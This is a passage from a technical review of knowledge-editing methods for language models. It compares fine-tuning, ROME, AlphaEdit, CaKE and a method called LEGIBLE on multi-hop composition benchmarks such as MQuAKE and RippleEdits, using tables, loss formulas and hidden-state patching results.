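Other questions check that the edit also applies to Prince's full name, and that it leaves his other siblings and his mother unchanged. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model could repeat and questions whose underlying facts it already knew. Even so, the early editing methods had average scores between 38% and 66%. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact usually worked better. For recent facts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 74.8% on Compositionality I with this prompt, compared with 47.8% with ROME.

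### When the edited object is the answer

The difference between the two compositionality tests in RippleEdits matters a great deal. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Zhiyun Shi, November 2026) applies the same distinction to MQuAKE. The table illustrates the distinction with Ada's change of citizenship and a hypothetical novel of hers, *Tides*. The accuracies are for ordinary fine-tuning of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

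| | Bridge question | Edited-answer question |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Who is the head of state of Ada's country? | Which country is the author of *Tides* a citizen of? |
| Role of Japan, the edited object | Bridge entity | Answer |
| Source of the second fact | Pretraining | The edit |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | About 30% | 81% to 89% |

MQuAKE contains far more edited-answer questions. Of its 4,879 two-hop cases, 2,425 change both facts, so their answer is always an edited object, and so is the answer in every case that changes only the second fact. In the sample of 300 cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 were edited-answer questions and 59 were bridge questions. If a and b are the accuracies on these two groups, then:

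overall accuracy = (241 × a + 59 × b) ÷ 300

With a = 81% and b = 30%, this gives 71%, the overall score Shi reports for fine-tuning. The model fails most bridge questions but still appears to do fairly well. Its overall score would be 65% even if it failed all of them.

A high score on edited-answer questions is also weak evidence of composition. A model that has learned to output "Japan" whenever a question mentions citizenship will get the question about *Tides* right without identifying its author. Fine-tuning seems to encourage this overgeneralisation. After an edit, Qwen2.5 correctly recalled only 42% of the facts it had previously recalled about other subjects of the same relation.

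Edited-answer questions aren't always easier, however. When He and colleagues used ROME on layer 5 of GPT-J, the model correctly answered 28.3% of two-hop questions after they edited the first fact, but only 3.9% after they edited the second. The update formula may explain the difference. Ada's name appears in a question about her country, so her representation, k, is present in the early layers and triggers the edit. If the question refers to her only as the author of *Tides*, the model has to identify her first, and by then it may already have passed the edited layer. Copying the edit into six layers raised accuracy on the second kind of question to 39.8%, but the share of tests in which the model still ranked the true answer higher for neighbouring subjects fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

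The method that scores higher on bridge questions can therefore score lower overall. In Shi's tests with Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that tries to protect other facts, scored 53% on bridge questions but 19% overall. CaKE, which trains on written reasoning tasks, scored 27% on bridge questions but 75% overall.

### A word to say or an entity to use

Missing knowledge doesn't explain why fine-tuning fails on bridge questions. The models in Shi's study recalled the edited facts 97% to 100% of the time after fine-tuning, and they could already recall 86% to 91% of the second facts before it. Shi argues that fine-tuning trains the model to output "Japan" when asked about Ada, mostly by changing its later layers. To find Japan's head of state, however, the model must represent "Ada's country" as Japan from the middle layers onward.

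Shi first used patching to find out when the second hop uses the bridge entity. The prompts described a country without naming it, and Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of the description with one that represented the right country, taken from running the same model on a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". On chains outside the main test, replacements in the early or middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the prompt named the country. Replacements in late layers didn't help, so they must come too late for the second hop. Blocking attention to the description from layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers had almost no effect, which suggests that the model has finished using it by then.

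Shi then examined these layers after fine-tuning. At layer 24, the typical distance between the hidden states of the description and the new entity was 0.79, up slightly from 0.70 before the edit, where 0 would mean the states were identical. The description was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions. This supports the other explanation for the old answers that Ju and colleagues observed, which is that the model still retrieves the old bridge entity.

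Replacing the description's hidden state with that of the new entity raised the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models' accuracy on bridge questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the hidden state of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The gain therefore depends on inserting the right entity's hidden state.

Shi slightly overstates the result in concluding that the second hop is intact and only the bridge entity is wrong, since the same replacement in the unedited Qwen2.5 gave 68%. Fine-tuning probably damaged some of the second facts, because the model also failed on 17% of the unrelated facts it had previously answered correctly.

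In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis with biomedical and academic facts. Their six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, learned at least 97% of the new facts but answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two of them. Copying the hidden state of the entity named in the question from one layer to another raised accuracy to between 18% and 54%, though these are upper estimates because Dai and colleagues chose the most effective layers. Copying adds no information, so the models must have stored facts that they weren't using.

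### Training the bridge to represent the new entity

If the diagnosis is right, fine-tuning should work better when it also makes "Ada's country" represent Japan inside the model. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, does this with two additional losses. For Ada's new citizenship, it works as follows:

1. The model names the role of the answer, which gives descriptions such as "the country of citizenship of Ada".
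2. The original model reads "This is about Japan", and LEGIBLE records its hidden state at "Japan" in the layer where the second hop finishes using the bridge entity.
3. Training on the new fact also pulls the hidden state at the end of each description towards the recorded one.
4. To limit side effects, training keeps the corresponding hidden states for three other people where they were.

If h is the hidden state for "the country of citizenship of Ada" and e is the recorded state for Japan, the losses are:

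read loss = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

total loss = ordinary loss + 3 × (read loss + keep loss)

The keep loss is the same kind of distance, measured between the hidden states for the other people before and after training. The training data contains no multi-hop questions.

The next table gives accuracy on 213 bridge questions from MQuAKE, then two more results for Qwen2.5. "Other facts kept" is the share of known facts about other subjects of the same relation that remained after the edit.

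| Method | Bridge, Qwen2.5-7B | Bridge, Llama 3 8B | Bridge, Qwen3-8B | All two-hop questions, Qwen2.5 | Other facts kept, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original chains | 54% | 51% | 52% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 71% | 42% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% | 75% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | 19% | 98% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| CaKE with LEGIBLE | 64% | 63% | 57% | 87% | 63% |

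The result seems to depend on the choice of target. Shi kept the layer, the weight and the descriptions the same but pulled the hidden state towards the vector that makes the model output "Japan". Accuracy on bridge questions fell to 22–23% across the three models. Using the model's input vector for the word as the target instead gave 25–27%. Balesni and colleagues had used similar targets when they tried to train the bridge entity directly, which may partly explain why that attempt failed.

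Two checks make it unlikely that the gains come from leaked answers or lenient scoring. For 31 of the 213 questions, the answer appears as a word in the fine-tuning text, for example in the name "University of Paris". Without these questions, LEGIBLE scores 66% on Qwen2.5 and fine-tuning scores 21%. Under a stricter score that rejects any response that also names the bridge entity or the old answer, LEGIBLE gets 50% and fine-tuning gets 15%.

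Edited facts surprisingly compose better than the model's own, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the second facts differ. For Ada, one score depends on knowing France's head of state and the other on knowing Japan's. But Shi also used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5 on facts it already knew, without changing their content, and tested them with second relations that weren't in the training data. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Some of the model's ordinary failures to compose therefore seem to have the same cause, which is that pretraining left the first fact in a form the second hop can't easily use.

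The method also helped on other tests. On Compositionality I in RippleEdits, LEGIBLE scored between 49% and 63% on the three models, while CaKE scored between 29% and 31%. Shi also used the partly fictional dataset of Balesni and colleagues, in which invented people have links to real things:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
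| LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Question names the real thing | 67% | 66% |

The last row shows how often the models knew the second fact. On Llama 3, LEGIBLE closed most of the gap to that rate. It taught the model 20 facts at a time, whereas the MQuAKE tests edited each case separately.

### The case for practising with new facts

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model needs practice using a new fact. Like Biran and colleagues, they conclude that the two hops happen in different layers. An edit confined to a few layers may therefore miss the hop that needs the new fact, so the model has to learn the fact in a way that makes it available throughout its layers.

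CaKE therefore fine-tunes all the layers on short reasoning tasks as well as on the fact itself. Suppose the new fact is that Ada is a citizen of Japan. In one task, three people are wearing red, blue and green, with Ada in green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. This gives the model practice in retrieving the fact after identifying the person. In another task, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must use Japan as a bridge entity to find the page that mentions Ada's country. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the tasks don't reveal the answers to real-world test questions.

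Yao and colleagues reported that on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops, Llama 3 8B scored 57.3% with CaKE and 27.6% with plain fine-tuning. The gain was smaller for the 70-billion-parameter version, from 53.2% to 65.4%, because plain fine-tuning already worked much better there. CaKE helped no matter which fact in the chain they edited, and it barely changed the models' scores on general benchmarks.

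These results seem to conflict with Shi's finding that CaKE does no better than fine-tuning on bridge questions. One reason may be that Shi's fine-tuning included six paraphrases of each edit. On two-hop questions overall, it scored 68% on Llama 3 8B, against 75% for CaKE. Some of the advantage that Yao and colleagues found could therefore come from more varied training text.

The book task may also be too easy because it states the second fact in the prompt. A model that has learned to produce the word "Japan" could match it with the same word in the prompt and read off the page number. To answer a question about Japan's head of state, the model has to retrieve the second fact from its weights. Practice tasks that draw on real second facts, with different facts for the test, would test the idea more fairly. The two remedies also work together, since adding LEGIBLE to CaKE gave the best overall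 score on Qwen2.5.

### Larger models and unfamiliar bridge entities

Nearly all of Shi's tests used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, LEGIBLE scored 78% on bridge questions, compared with 38% for fine-tuning and 61% for the model's original facts. Fine-tuning therefore still performed poorly at that size, though it scored eight points higher than on the 7-billion-parameter version. Models like GPT-6 Astra are far better at latent composition, so methods like LEGIBLE may be less necessary for them.

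A more basic limit is that the models already knew all the bridge entities. LEGIBLE copies the model's existing representation of Japan, which gives the second hop access to facts about the country. The original model has no such facts about an invented person such as Hay. They would have to come from the same fine-tuning, and Shi's experiments don't test whether the model could then combine the two new facts.

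A few results cover chains in which both facts are new. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning recalled the first of two new facts but didn't combine them, while a model trained with the proposed method did. Dai and colleagues nearly doubled Qwen2.5's accuracy on such chains by training a middle layer to represent the entity named in the question as a later layer does. In Shi's tests, where the second fact came from pretraining, Dai and colleagues' method scored 23% on bridge questions, below ordinary fine-tuning. The best remedy may therefore depend on whether the second fact is new. Running both methods on the same chains, with the second fact learned either in pretraining or in fine-tuning, could test this.
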